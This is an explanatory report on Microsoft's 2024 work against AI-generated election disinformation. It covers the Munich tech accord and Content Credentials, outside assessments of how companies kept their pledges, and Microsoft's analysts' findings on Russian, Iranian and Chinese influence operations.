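# Microsoft's 2024 work on AI-generated election disinformation and deepfakes

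## Why Microsoft took up election deepfakes in 2024

Microsoft began preparing to limit the use of AI to deceive voters in November 2023, with a set of election pledges, because an unusually large number of elections were due in 2024 and convincing fakes had become cheap to make. In February 2024 it helped launch a voluntary agreement among technology companies at the Munich Security Conference. Over the year its analysts published reports on Russian, Iranian and Chinese attempts to sway opinion abroad, and in July it asked the US Congress for new laws against abusive AI-generated content.

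A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording, made or altered with AI, that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. In October 2023, for example, a recording appeared on the social network X in which Keir Starmer, then leader of the British opposition, seemed to swear at his staff. *On the way to deep fake democracy* (Łabuz and Nehring, 2026), a survey of deepfakes in the election campaigns of 2023, reports that the recording drew nearly 1.5 million hits.

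A cheapfake is a deceptive edit, staged clip or false caption made without AI. Before Slovakia's election in September 2023, Peter Marček, a former member of parliament, shared a real video with a false caption, which said it showed American soldiers near a bridge in Bratislava. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reported that fact-checkers at the news agency AFP found the soldiers were Italians helping to protect Slovak airspace.

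An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort, often by a state, to shift opinion in a target population. It may use deepfakes, cheapfakes or neither. China's government, for example, employs more than 230 state media staff and affiliates who pose as independent social media influencers, with a combined following of at least 103 million, according to Microsoft's *China, North Korea pursue new targets while honing cyber capabilities*, a summary of its analysts' findings from September 2023.

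### The alarm about 2024

Estimates of the size of the election year vary with what people counted. Smith and Hutson (2023), in *Microsoft announces new steps to help protect elections*, wrote that more than two billion people would have the chance to vote in national elections over the following 14 months. Łabuz and Nehring cite 3.65 billion people for 2024, but that figure covers everyone the major elections would affect. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, counted more than 65 countries with elections between the start of March and the end of the year.

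Smith gave that count in Microsoft's *Meeting the moment* (2024), where he also described a demonstration by the company's researchers. In 2023 they used off-the-shelf products and less than $20 of computing time to make videos of Smith giving speeches in Spanish and Mandarin. The voice sounded like his and the lip movements matched the words. Smith speaks no more than a few words of either language, but he thought the videos would look genuine to anyone who did not know him.

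Viewers cannot reliably spot such fakes by eye. Microsoft's *Protecting the Public from Abusive AI-Generated Content* (2024), the white paper containing its requests to Congress, cites an experiment in which adults from the general population correctly identified deepfake videos 46% of the time, no better than guessing. Middle school students were correct 58% of the time, and students at Carnegie Mellon University, many of them familiar with AI, were correct 80% of the time. In a separate study of still images, participants distinguished real from generated images 61.3% of the time.

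### The Slovak recording

The most often cited case came from Slovakia. On 28 September 2023, two days before a parliamentary election, a video lasting two minutes and 13 seconds began to circulate. It showed two still photographs, one of Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal, pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, and one of Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the news outlet Denník N. On the soundtrack, their voices seemed to discuss buying votes in Roma settlements and a hidden payment to Tódová, but the conversation never took place.

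*Fake voices of Europe*, published by the International Press Institute, a press freedom organisation, traces how the video spread that day. The video's metadata give a creation time of 10:04 a.m. At 12:05 p.m. Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister with pro-Kremlin views, posted it on his Telegram channel. Marček put it on Facebook at about 3 p.m. Denník N called it a hoax at 3:58, the police issued a warning at 4:41, and AFP published a full analysis shortly before 10 p.m. Facebook then labelled the video as false but left Marček's post up. An AFP fact-checker told Kőváry Sólymos that the video had more than 100,000 views, about half of them through Marček.

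All of this happened during a 48-hour moratorium, when Slovak media may not report on the election and politicians may not comment on it. Denník N still published a rebuttal within an hour of the Facebook post, but the moratorium left the press little room to explain the hoax to people who had already heard it.

Nobody has publicly identified who made the recording. Harabin had forwarded the video from a hidden account, and it has not been traced further. On the same morning, the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of using bribery and blackmail to secure a victory for Šimečka's party, closely matching the story in the recording. The official who led the Slovak interior ministry's centre on hybrid threats saw the resemblance but could not prove a connection. The International Press Institute calls the episode an example of Russia's information war, which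 is plausible but goes beyond the evidence.

Šimečka's party, Progressive Slovakia, lost with just under 18% of the vote. Smer, the party of the former prime minister Robert Fico, who opposed military aid to Ukraine, won 22.9%. Newspapers soon asked whether this was the first election that a deepfake had swung. Exit polls seemed to support the idea, because they had put Šimečka ahead on the night. But De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, point out that distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters, so the exit polls probably understated his vote. Most polls before the election had Smer in front, and NDI's *Slovakia's September 2023 Election* (2023), an analysis by an American democracy organisation, describes the victory as "not entirely unexpected".

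The polls cannot show whether the recording changed the result. The last published surveys finished their interviews on 26 September, before the recording existed. Progressive Slovakia's result was close to its average in the final six polls, while Smer's was about three points above its average. Late deciders, voters the pollsters had missed, or the recording itself could explain that gap. No survey separates these causes, and Łabuz and Nehring acknowledge that researchers have no accepted method for measuring a deepfake's effect on an election result. De Nadal and Jančárik add that Fico had a receptive audience anyway. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the vote, and pro-Kremlin websites had been active in the country since at least 2010. De Nadal and Jančárik also warn against concluding that the recording was harmless, because private messaging hides much of a clip's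 reach and because prominent politicians shared this one.

Elsewhere, there was less evidence of damage than the alarm suggested. Łabuz and Nehring started with 85 elections scheduled for 2023 and 2024 and found reported deepfakes in 11 countries. They suspected any influence on the outcome in only two, Slovakia and Turkey, and considered neither case decisive. They relied mainly on news reports in English, so they will have missed some incidents. They prefer to speak of "pollution" of the information environment and argue that talk of an "information apocalypse" may lead people to distrust genuine recordings. At the start of 2024, Microsoft could therefore point to a growing number of incidents and the falling cost of making deepfakes, but not to a proven case of a stolen election.

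### Microsoft's double position

Smith divided technology companies into those whose AI products can create deepfakes and those whose services can spread them, and placed Microsoft in both groups. The company develops AI models and hosts them on Azure, its cloud computing service. It makes synthetic voices and offers image generators in Copilot, Bing and Microsoft Designer. It also runs LinkedIn and a gaming network, where users can post content that they or others have made.

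This lets the company observe misuse both in the prompts people type into its tools and in the material that appears on its services. Smith's phrase "visibility to the full range of the evolution of the problem" somewhat overstates what Microsoft can see. The Slovak recording spread through Telegram, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, none of which Microsoft owns, and nothing links it to a Microsoft tool. Acting alone, Microsoft would have had little chance of seeing the recording early and could not have taken it down, which is a practical argument for an industry-wide agreement.

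The same position gives Microsoft commercial reasons to care, one of which is its reputation. Shortly before Microsoft published its general plan in February 2024, sexually explicit deepfakes of the singer Taylor Swift spread online, and some reports traced them to Microsoft Designer. The company said it had seen no evidence of this but had strengthened its filters, according to Neowin's *Microsoft President Brad Smith outlines how it will fight "abusive AI-generated content"*. Microsoft also has products to promote, and in its November 2023 pledges it pointed campaigns and election offices towards Microsoft 365 for Campaigns, Azure for Elections and a new service for signing media.

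Microsoft also had an interest in regulation. It co-founded the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose open standard attaches a signed history to a media file, and in the white paper it asks Congress to require AI providers to label synthetic content with provenance tools. Such a law might well help voters, but it would also suit a company that had already built the tools. That interest is relevant when weighing Microsoft's account of both the threat and the remedies.

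### The teams involved

Four groups inside the company did most of the work. The Microsoft Threat Analysis Center, or MTAC, tracks influence operations linked to states. It grew out of Miburo, a small New York State firm founded by Clint Watts in 2012 that followed influence campaigns in 16 languages, according to CRN's *Microsoft Acquires Firm That Specializes In Identifying Foreign Cyber Threats*. Microsoft announced the purchase in June 2022 and completed it on 1 July (Microsoft, 2022). Watts, a former army officer and FBI agent, stayed on to lead the team, which was first called the Digital Threat Analysis Center, according to his Milken Institute speaker's biography, *Clint Watts*. MTAC's publications are the main evidence for Microsoft's claims about foreign interference, though they contain minor errors. In one, the analysts call the 2023 Slovak election presidential, when it was parliamentary.

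Democracy Forward is Microsoft's programme for elections and journalism. Its director of information integrity, Matt Masterson, spoke for the company at a US Senate forum on AI and elections on 8 November 2023. In his written remarks, Masterson (2023) listed generative AI, war and state interference among the concerns surrounding the coming presidential election.

Data scientists and engineers at the AI for Good Lab made the inexpensive videos of Smith. By early 2024 they had shifted more of their effort to identifying deepfakes. The Digital Crimes Unit had spent years pursuing counterfeiters of Microsoft software, using features such as invisible watermarks on discs. Smith now wanted the unit's investigators to look for early signs of criminal use of AI.

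### From pledges to a plan

Microsoft published its election pledges on 7 November 2023. Smith and Hutson set out four principles behind them. Voters should have authoritative information about elections. Candidates should be able to show which material comes from their campaign and have recourse when someone uses AI to distort their likeness. Campaigns should have affordable protection against cyberattacks, and election authorities should have the tools to run a secure vote.

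Five steps followed from these principles:

1. Microsoft would launch Content Credentials as a Service, which lets a campaign attach a signed record under the C2PA standard to its images and videos, so that anyone can check who made them and whether they have changed since.
2. A new "Campaign Success Team" would advise campaigns on AI and cybersecurity.
3. An "Election Communications Hub" would give election authorities direct access to Microsoft's security staff in the days and weeks before a vote.
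4. The company would support new laws, beginning with the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bipartisan Senate bill against deceptive AI depictions of federal candidates in political advertisements.
5. Bing, its search engine, would direct voters to official sources, and MTAC would publish regular reports on foreign interference.

MTAC issued the first of those reports on the same day.

By the end of 2023, Smith recalled, officials in many capitals were discussing deepfakes, and too few people were acting on them together. In January 2024 voters in New Hampshire received automated calls in an imitation of President Biden's voice. On 13 February Smith (2024), in *Combating abusive AI-generated content*, set out a broader plan, which covered financial fraud, non-consensual pornography and bullying as well as elections. It has six areas:

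1. Safety architecture. Microsoft would test its AI systems for weaknesses, block abusive prompts and quickly ban users who misuse the tools.
2. Provenance and watermarking. It would extend signed records of origin to all its tools that create or alter images, and explore watermarks to reinforce them.
3. Protection of its own services. It would find and remove deceptive or abusive material on LinkedIn, its gaming network and other consumer services.
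4. Collaboration with other companies, governments and civil society.
5. New legislation against the abuse of AI.
6. Public education, so that people learn to question what they see and hear.

Some of the three 2024 efforts fit this plan better than others. The Munich accord, which followed three days later, put the fourth area into practice, and its commitments apply much of the rest of the plan to elections, from safeguards on AI tools to public education. The white paper of 30 July belongs to the fifth area and, like the plan, covers much more than elections. Its best-known proposal, a federal deepfake fraud statute, deals mainly with scams, and Microsoft continued to back separate legislation on election deepfakes. None of the six areas is devoted to MTAC's reports, which fulfil the promise of November 2023 and provide evidence for the other two efforts about how foreign governments were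 using AI.

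## The Munich accord and how Microsoft carried it out

Twenty technology companies announced the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections on 16 February 2024 at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting of political and military leaders. The accord is a voluntary statement of goals and commitments with no legal force. Smith said it grew out of a feeling, late in 2023, that time was running out. In his launch post for Microsoft, he credited staff at many companies and named no lead author. Several of the companies had made similar promises to the White House in July 2023.

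By mid-May six more companies had joined: Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp and TrueMedia. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2024) listed 26 signatories when Warner, then chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, asked each of them in a letter what it had done. Zefr, an advertising technology firm, became the 27th. Microsoft owns LinkedIn, an original signatory, and GitHub, a code-sharing site, so three of the 27 signatories belonged to one corporate group.

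### What the accord covers

*A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024), the full text of the accord, defines Deceptive AI Election Content as "convincing AI-generated audio, video, and images" that either "deceptively fake or alter the appearance, voice, or actions" of candidates, election officials and other "key stakeholders in a democratic election", or give voters false information about "when, where, and how they can lawfully vote".

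This definition covers a clone of a candidate's voice, such as the one in the fake Biden call that discouraged New Hampshire Democrats from voting in the primary. But the commitments on detection and response apply only to the signatories' online platforms. The accord can help against fakes spread by phone only through safeguards on the tools used to make them.

The definition leaves out text, so it doesn't cover an AI-written fake news article or a chatbot's wrong written answer about where to vote. CyberScoop's *AI companies promise to protect our elections* (2024) described a January 2024 study in which five well-known chat models regularly gave false answers to questions about elections.

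The accord also does not cover videos staged with actors, like the one Russian operators made about Kamala Harris later that year, because they need no AI. The signatories acknowledged that cheapfakes can serve the same purposes as deepfakes, but their eight commitments do not cover cheapfakes.

AI satire is harder to classify, because a realistic parody may pass as genuine once somebody reposts it without its caption. The signatories left such cases to each platform, which should consider the context and protect satirical and political expression.

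The accord also excludes models intended for research or mainly for business customers, which is a large exclusion for Microsoft. Copilot, Bing Image Creator and Designer are consumer products and are clearly covered. Azure OpenAI Service, which businesses use to build OpenAI's models into their own software, appears to be the kind of product the signatories meant to exempt, but a business can use it to run an app for the general public. The accord does not specify who is responsible for a deepfake made with such an app.

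Microsoft did more on Azure than the accord required. In its reply to Warner, Microsoft (2024) wrote that images from Azure OpenAI and from its most popular consumer generators carry Content Credentials. Warner had also asked whether licence terms oblige other companies that build on Microsoft's products to attach such labels, but Microsoft did not answer. It listed only image generators and described no labelling of its synthetic voices, although the Slovak and New Hampshire fakes both relied on sound.

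### The eight commitments

Smith sorted the commitments into three groups:

- Making deepfakes harder to create. Signatories would (1) develop technology such as watermarks, signed metadata and detection software, and (2) assess their models for election risks.
- Detecting and responding to deepfakes. They would (3) look for deceptive content on their platforms, (4) address what they found, and (5) share good practice and tools with each other.
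- Transparency and resilience. They would (6) tell the public how they handle such content, (7) consult civil society groups and academics, and (8) support public education.

The accord's wording is soft. Signatories were "working toward" machine-readable labels, "seeking to detect" deceptive content, "seeking to appropriately address" it and "exploring pathways" for sharing tools. Many of the concrete measures are only examples of what a company might do. The promise to assess models is firmer, but the signatories set no standard for the assessments and did not require companies to publish them. They also set no numerical targets, appointed no auditor and agreed on no penalties.

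Smith's description of the accord went further than its text. He wrote that the first group calls for the safety measures in Microsoft's own February plan, such as blocked prompts and rapid bans, but the accord mentions none of them. He also made promises for Microsoft alone, including a published policy on deceptive election content and a fast appeals process for users whose material the company removed.

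### How Content Credentials work

The technical centre of Microsoft's effort was the C2PA standard. It works in four steps:

1. When a tool creates or edits a file, it writes a record that can include who made the file, when, with which product and whether AI was involved.
2. The tool computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the content, and adds it to the record.
3. The organisation responsible signs the record with a private cryptographic key.
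4. A website or checking tool verifies the signature and computes the hash again. A mismatch reveals that somebody has changed the file or the record.

On LinkedIn, images and videos that carry this record have a small "Cr" icon in the corner. Clicking the icon shows the file's source and history, including any use of AI.

The signature exposes tampering but doesn't prevent anyone from removing the whole record. A screenshot creates a new file without it. The Brennan Center (2024), a left-leaning policy institute at New York University, called the C2PA marking "trivially easy to remove in seconds". A file without credentials may therefore be genuine, a fake whose maker removed them, or the product of a tool that never attached any. LinkedIn automatically labels AI images only if their credentials are still attached, and a person trying to deceive voters has a strong reason to remove them.

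Smith wanted to add watermarks and fingerprints because the provenance record attached to a file can be stripped. An invisible watermark is a signal within the image or sound, so it can survive the loss of the record. A fingerprint is a code computed from the image and kept in a secure database alongside its provenance record. If someone finds a stripped copy, a matching fingerprint can lead back to the record. Microsoft conceded in its July 2024 white paper that people can attack every such method, including by adding false signals, and wrote that it was still exploring both.

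Credentials are more useful to honest senders, such as a campaign that signs its real videos. Voters can then check the videos, and opponents have a harder time dismissing them as fake. Microsoft built its election tools around this use and also asked Congress to require labels on synthetic content.

### What Microsoft delivered

The reporting page for candidates opened on the day of the launch. Smith presented it as helping the "global detection of deepfakes", but according to Microsoft's reply to Warner, candidates and campaigns can report deepfakes of the candidate only if they appear on Microsoft's own platforms. Other users can report AI content on those platforms that is deceptive about how to vote. A recording that spread on Telegram and Facebook, as the Slovak one did, would not qualify. In the letter and its two later progress statements, Microsoft gave no figures for reports, response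 times or removals.

The signing service promised in November 2023 became a set of Content Integrity tools, including Content Integrity Certify and Content Integrity Check. Certify, a pilot for campaigns in the United States and the EU, election authorities, and selected news organisations, lets users attach credentials to their own media. Check lets anyone look for credentials in a file. The camera company Truepic, a fellow signatory, supplied technology for signing photographs, video and audio as they are recorded. Microsoft did not publish how many organisations joined the pilot or how many files they signed. In a January 2025 reply to the Brennan Center, Masterson named one public official who had used the credentials, Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes.

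Microsoft's detection work is just as hard to measure, because the company published no count of election deepfakes found. Its AI for Good Lab built detection models, and the company gave data, staff time and software to TrueMedia, a non-profit that offered free deepfake checks to journalists and governments. TrueMedia shut down on 14 January 2025, after releasing its technology for others to use.

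Microsoft published its election content policy, which prohibits making or spreading deceptive AI election content. Its letter to Warner mentions no appeals process. In April 2024, GitHub changed its rules to ban projects designed to produce disinformation with synthetic media. It later reported acting against some of these projects but did not say how many.

Microsoft's most complete figures are for training. In the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), which covers February to September, Microsoft reported more than 150 sessions for political groups in 23 countries, with over 4,700 participants. Masterson's reply four months later covered a longer period but gave vaguer and lower figures of hundreds of sessions in more than 20 countries, with "over three thousand participants". The count of 23 countries is also hard to reconcile with the white paper, which describes briefings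 for parties and candidates across all 27 EU member states. A session in Brussels may have served parties from several countries, but Microsoft did not explain the difference.

Microsoft's advertising campaign, "Check. Recheck. Vote.", ran in the EU, Britain and the United States. By September it had reached more than 350 million people outside the United States and drawn almost three million responses, such as clicks. By the end of the American campaign, its ads had been shown over 30 million times and had drawn more than 20,000 visits to official election websites, or roughly one visit for every 1,500 showings. These figures measure exposure, not whether anyone became better at resisting a deepfake.

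In May 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a $2 million Societal Resilience Fund. Masterson's reply gives the results by recipient:

- Older Adults Technology Services, part of the American seniors' organisation AARP, trained 93 partner organisations and distributed a guide to AI among the 500,000 people it serves.
- International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy, trained election authorities from 26 countries and planned to reach about 40 more in the first half of 2025.
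- The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, published ten case studies on the responsible use of synthetic media.
- C2PA prepared teaching materials for release in February 2025.

Some of this work came too late for the elections of 2024, though it may help in later ones.

Microsoft also promised an annual transparency report, which Smith said would contain the company's policies and data on how it applied them. None of Microsoft's three progress statements, the last from January 2025, mentions such a report. Microsoft did report regularly under the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation, but that is a separate commitment.

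### The Brennan Center's assessment

The broadest outside review is the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI*, published on 13 February 2025. Its researchers rated every commitment as met, partially met or not met in each of three sets of documents: the replies to Warner's letter of May 2024, the progress update of September 2024, and answers to their own request in December. A company's final score on a commitment was its best rating across the three.

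The researchers did not check whether the companies' statements were true. The appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), explains that they assumed good faith and gave the top rating to companies that reported most of the actions listed as examples in the accord. The scores therefore measure how fully companies described their work and are weak evidence of what that work achieved.

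Many companies did badly even on this generous test. Washington Technology's *Major tech companies pledge efforts to monitor AI-based content* (2024) reported 19 replies to Warner from 24 companies by August, and Warner saw "areas for significant improvement" in the replies. The Brennan Center, which rated subsidiaries separately, found that 85% of signatories had eventually given the senator some information. Fewer than half contributed to the progress update, and only 12 of the 27 answered the Center's request. Across the three rounds, the companies' submissions addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments.

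Microsoft was one of six companies that responded every time. The Brennan Center (2025) gave it and LinkedIn these final scores:

| Commitment | Microsoft | LinkedIn |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technology to reduce risk | Met | Met |
| 2. Assessing models | Not met | Not met |
| 3. Detection | Met | Met |
| 4. Response | Met | Partially met |
| 5. Sharing across the industry | Met | Not met |
| 6. Transparency | Partially met | Not met |
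| 7. Work with civil society | Met | Not met |
| 8. Public awareness | Met | Not met |

OpenAI scored "met" on all eight, while NetApp, which submitted nothing, met none. LinkedIn scored low partly because the researchers counted material in Microsoft's letters and emails towards its score only where that material named LinkedIn.

Microsoft's one "not met" rating is probably too harsh on its conduct. The company had worked with NewsGuard, an organisation of journalists that rates news sources, to test Designer for misleading images, and described this in the white paper but not in its submissions. The "met" for detection may be too generous, because it is based on the existence of tools and reporting channels whose results nobody outside Microsoft could examine. The "partially met" for transparency is the best supported rating, because the researchers found no report on removals of deceptive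 election content from any Microsoft product.

### Was a voluntary accord worth having?

Critics had foreseen that it would be hard to tell whether the companies kept their pledges. In 2024 the Brennan Center called the pledges "entirely unenforceable" and asked for monthly reports on staffing, spending, risk assessments and removals. Dhanaraj Thakur of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, told CyberScoop that the larger problem was accountability for what the companies were doing and how well it worked. Dave Leichtman of Microsoft replied that "the proof is in the pudding" and that people could judge the companies after the election, but people had little data to judge them by once it was over.

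Another objection concerns open models, which anyone can download and run. The Brennan Center argued that the pledges lacked credibility coming from Meta and Stability AI, which released such models without effective safeguards. The accord covers "open foundational models" but exempts those intended for research, and none of its commitments addresses what happens after a model is downloaded. The developer can then no longer block prompts or ban users, and whoever runs the model may be able to switch off its watermark.

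Smith argued for the accord on the grounds that elections were weeks away and companies could act before legislators did. To show the value of joint action, he pointed to earlier cooperation against terrorist content and child abuse. He did not offer the accord as a substitute for law, and wrote that protecting elections was a task for elected leaders because "no one elected any tech executive". The Brennan Center accepted that the pledges could make a real difference if companies carried them out robustly.

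The need to act quickly is a good reason to start with voluntary promises, but it does not justify the lack of a common reporting form, which would have caused no delay. The comparison with earlier joint action also proved weaker than Smith suggested. Warner asked each company to commit to a shared database of harmful synthetic content. Microsoft answered that existing databases, which let companies recognise known terrorist or child abuse material, depend on clear shared definitions, and it did not commit to a new database. The accord had given the companies a shared definition of election deepfakes, but each still applied its own policies.

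### After 2024

The commitments ran only "through 2024", and the signatories appear to have let them lapse. No public renewal followed for 2025 or for the US midterm elections of November 2026. The Munich Security Conference brought signatories and political leaders together in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024, then held a round table on the accord's future with 25 participants in February 2025. Its account of these meetings mentions no new commitments. Around that time, an article at Just Security treated the accord's term as over and urged companies to adopt something more lasting.

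On 16 March 2026 Warner wrote to technology companies again. Warner (2026) described the 2024 accord and C2PA as among the "only meaningful interventions" against manipulated media before the midterms, and named no successor to the accord. Several of his requests address gaps in the accord. He asked for licence terms that require business customers to label content, a public database of violations, and sharing of detection methods. Microsoft was among the recipients, according to Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms*. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compares plans that the three companies had drawn up individually by June.

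## What Microsoft's analysts found about foreign use of AI

Microsoft counted the work of its Threat Analysis Center (MTAC) towards the accord's commitments on detecting and responding to deepfakes. Between November 2023 and October 2024, the team published five reports on foreign attempts to sway the US presidential election and one on operations by China and North Korea. Its analysts found that Russia, Iran and China were using generative AI, but that the fakes with the largest audiences were mostly cheapfakes, which used actors, simple editing and copied logos.

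### How MTAC works

The "actors" MTAC tracks are coordinated networks rather than individuals. According to Microsoft's *5 things you need to know about tracking today's nation-state threats* (2025), analysts identify an actor when a group of accounts, websites or blogs uses the same techniques and infrastructure to send a consistent message to a specific audience. Many actors are private companies working for governments. Microsoft often labels an actor with a number at first, such as Storm-1516, and may later replace it with a name. The Chinese network Storm-1376, which other researchers call Spamouflage, became Taizi Flood in 2024.

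Analysts attribute new material largely by recognising operators' habits, since operators tend to repeat what has worked. During the 2024 campaign, MTAC could be fairly sure within minutes who was responsible for a piece of content. The method's weakness is that others can imitate a network's habits once Microsoft has described them publicly.

Some of Microsoft's reports state how sure the analysts were. *Same targets, new playbooks* attributes a set of fake American accounts to the Chinese Communist Party with "moderate confidence", which in intelligence work usually means that the evidence is credible but too thin for a firm conclusion. *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024) says that the teams running two covert propaganda outlets "almost certainly" worked under ANO Dialog, a Russian state organisation. Many other attributions have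 no stated level of confidence.

Microsoft's election series began with *Protecting Election 2024 from foreign malign influence* (2023), which adopted US intelligence's distinction between election influence and election interference. Influence covers any foreign effort to affect a vote, including efforts to shape voters' opinions. Interference is the part of influence aimed at the technical side of an election, such as voter registration. MTAC watched for both, but in its reports AI appears almost entirely as a tool for shaping opinion.

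By the time Microsoft published *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024), MTAC and three other Microsoft teams were logging states' uses of generative AI. Some uses were invisible to ordinary readers. For *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024), analysts searched web pages' source code for traces of AI writing tools. Microsoft published the last report, *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024), two weeks before the vote.

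| Report | Main subject | Finding on AI |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Early signs of foreign interest in the US election | Russian actors would probably use generative AI |
| April 2024, East Asia | China and North Korea | Chinese actors used AI content around Taiwan's election |
| April 2024 | Russian campaign against US support for Ukraine | Simple fakes spread further than full deepfakes |
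| August 2024 | Iranian hacking and fake news sites | Nearly all actors had tried AI, and many had returned to older methods |
| September 2024 | Russian campaign against Kamala Harris | One Russian group used AI to produce more than its staff otherwise could |
| October 2024 | Final weeks of the campaign | A Russian deepfake of Harris drew little engagement |

### AI in the Chinese and Iranian campaigns

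Taiwan's election on 13 January 2024 was the first in which Microsoft saw a state use AI content to influence a foreign vote, according to its report *China tests US voter fault lines and ramps AI content*. On election day, Storm-1376 posted recordings in which Terry Gou, the owner of the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, seemed to endorse a candidate. Gou had left the race two months earlier and formally endorsed nobody. A forged letter containing the same endorsement had circulated a few days before, and Taiwanese fact-checkers had debunked it. YouTube removed the recordings before they reached many people.

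The East Asia report calls the voice "likely" AI-generated because Gou never made the statement. That proves the recordings were fake, but a human impersonator could have made them. The same network also posted memes that were more clearly AI-generated. They accused William Lai, the ruling party's candidate, of embezzlement and counted down the days to his party's removal from power. Their text was in simplified characters, which mainland China uses and Taiwan does not. Lai won, and Microsoft found little evidence that China's recent AI content had swayed opinion in the United States or elsewhere.

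Iran used AI less visibly. A network that Microsoft calls Storm-2035 ran four websites that posed as American news outlets. Nio Thinker insulted Donald Trump for a liberal readership, while Savannah Time claimed to be a trusted source of conservative news in Georgia. The August 2024 report found that the operators were probably using AI tools to write headlines and rephrase articles stolen from American publications, which hid the source and helped the sites rank in search results. One of the sites published about ten articles a week. Microsoft had seen little promotion of the sites on social media.

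A week after that report, OpenAI closed ChatGPT accounts belonging to the same network, according to a note by FDD (2024), an American think tank. OpenAI found that the operation had not reached a wide audience, as Paganini (2024) reported in *OpenAI dismantled an Iranian influence operation targeting the U.S. presidential election*. The operation continued despite the closures, and in October MTAC counted about eight new articles per outlet each week.

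Iran's most consequential operation of the election campaign was a hack. In June 2024, a unit of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps used a former adviser's compromised account to send a phishing email to a senior official of a presidential campaign. Microsoft described no use of AI in the attack. The target was Trump's campaign, according to *Microsoft traces fake Kamala Harris hit-and-run video back to Russian troll farm* (Swenson, 2024). In September, US prosecutors charged three members of the Guard over a hack-and-leak operation against that campaign.

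### Storm-1516's staged videos

The Russian network Storm-1516 drew some of the largest audiences in MTAC's reports. According to the April 2024 report, its campaigns usually unfold in four steps:

1. A supposed whistleblower or citizen journalist makes a scandalous claim in a video on a channel created for the purpose.
2. Websites that seem unconnected to the channel, but belong to the network or cooperate with it, report the claim as news. Some operate from the Middle East and Africa. Others, such as DC Weekly, imitate American outlets.
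3. Russian officials, expatriates and sympathisers spread the articles.
4. After days or weeks, Americans repeat the story, probably without knowing where it began.

On 2 September 2024 the network released a video in which an actor in a wheelchair accused Harris of paralysing her in a hit-and-run in San Francisco in 2011. The video was presented as coming from KBSF-TV, a local television station that did not exist. Swenson reported that the station's website was about a week old and full of plagiarised articles, that the X-rays in the video came from medical journals, and that the video and the accompanying article spelled the supposed victim's name differently. Some social media users noticed these flaws at once, but others shared the story in outrage.

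Later that month another actor, dressed as a park ranger, claimed in a video that Harris had killed an endangered rhinoceros in Zambia. MTAC called the video scripted and unconvincing, and said the network's skill lay in building a superficial trail of evidence. A viewer who searches for the story finds an article, a video and a post by a correspondent for the Russian state broadcaster RT, which seem to confirm one another.

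MTAC contrasted the hit-and-run video with a mid-September deepfake in which an AI-generated version of Harris's voice said that Trump could not even "die with dignity", a reference to the attempts on his life. The deepfake received tens of thousands of views on X after an RT correspondent posted it, while the staged video received millions of impressions. Microsoft took this as evidence that traditional techniques had "much more impact and reach".

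The two figures are only loosely comparable, because the deepfake's covers only X while the staged hit-and-run video's covers several platforms. An impression may also mean only that a post appeared on someone's screen. In its September report, Microsoft gave no figure for the hit-and-run video but reported "millions of views" for a different Storm-1516 video, which showed a staged assault on a supposed Trump supporter. Both may have reached millions, since Swenson also reported that level for the hit-and-run video. Definitions alone cannot explain the large gap between the deepfake and the hit-and-run video, but the two also differed in their stories and in who promoted them. Comparing one pair of videos cannot show that the use of AI made the difference.

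### The case for simple fakes

In the April 2024 report, MTAC's analysts wrote that polished deepfake videos had not deceived the public on a large scale, though many people had expected them to. False stories under the logo of a real news outlet gained several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video the analysts had assessed. They predicted that the simplest manipulations would probably have the most impact in the American election too.

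The prediction did not dismiss AI. The analysts described five conditions under which AI content was more likely to deceive:

- **AI added to real footage.** A false soundtrack on a genuine video is cheaper and more convincing than a video that is false throughout.
- **Audio.** A voice takes less data and computing power to fake than a video, and it offers fewer visual clues to anyone trying to expose it. The report's example is the Slovak recording of 2023.
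- **Private settings.** A crowd on social media is good at spotting fakes. Someone who receives a phone call or a direct message has nobody to compare notes with.
- **Moments of crisis.** Frightened people judge less carefully, and the facts may not yet be clear. During the 2023 wildfires on the Hawaiian island of Maui, Storm-1376 used AI images to support a claim that the US government had started the fires with a "weather weapon".
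- **Little-known targets.** Voters have seen a presidential candidate many times and notice when something is wrong. They have no such familiarity with a local election worker.

These conditions are plausible, but MTAC's support for them is uneven. Its analysts can see least in private settings, so the claim about those settings rests more on reasoning than on observation. The Harris deepfake also drew little attention even though it met two or three of the conditions, since it added false audio to a video and concerned an attempted assassination. Harris's fame may explain this. If so, one condition can outweigh several others, and the report does not indicate which matter most.

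A video that was harder to assess appeared on X on 16 October. In it, a man accused Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, of sexually assaulting him at the school where Walz had taught. MTAC counted nearly 5 million views in less than 24 hours, although Microsoft's blog post introducing the same report put the figure at more than 5 million (Microsoft, 2024). The analysts attributed the video to Storm-1516 with moderate confidence. They saw signs of manipulation, and fact-checkers also called the video manipulated, but other researchers disagreed about the kind and extent of the manipulation.

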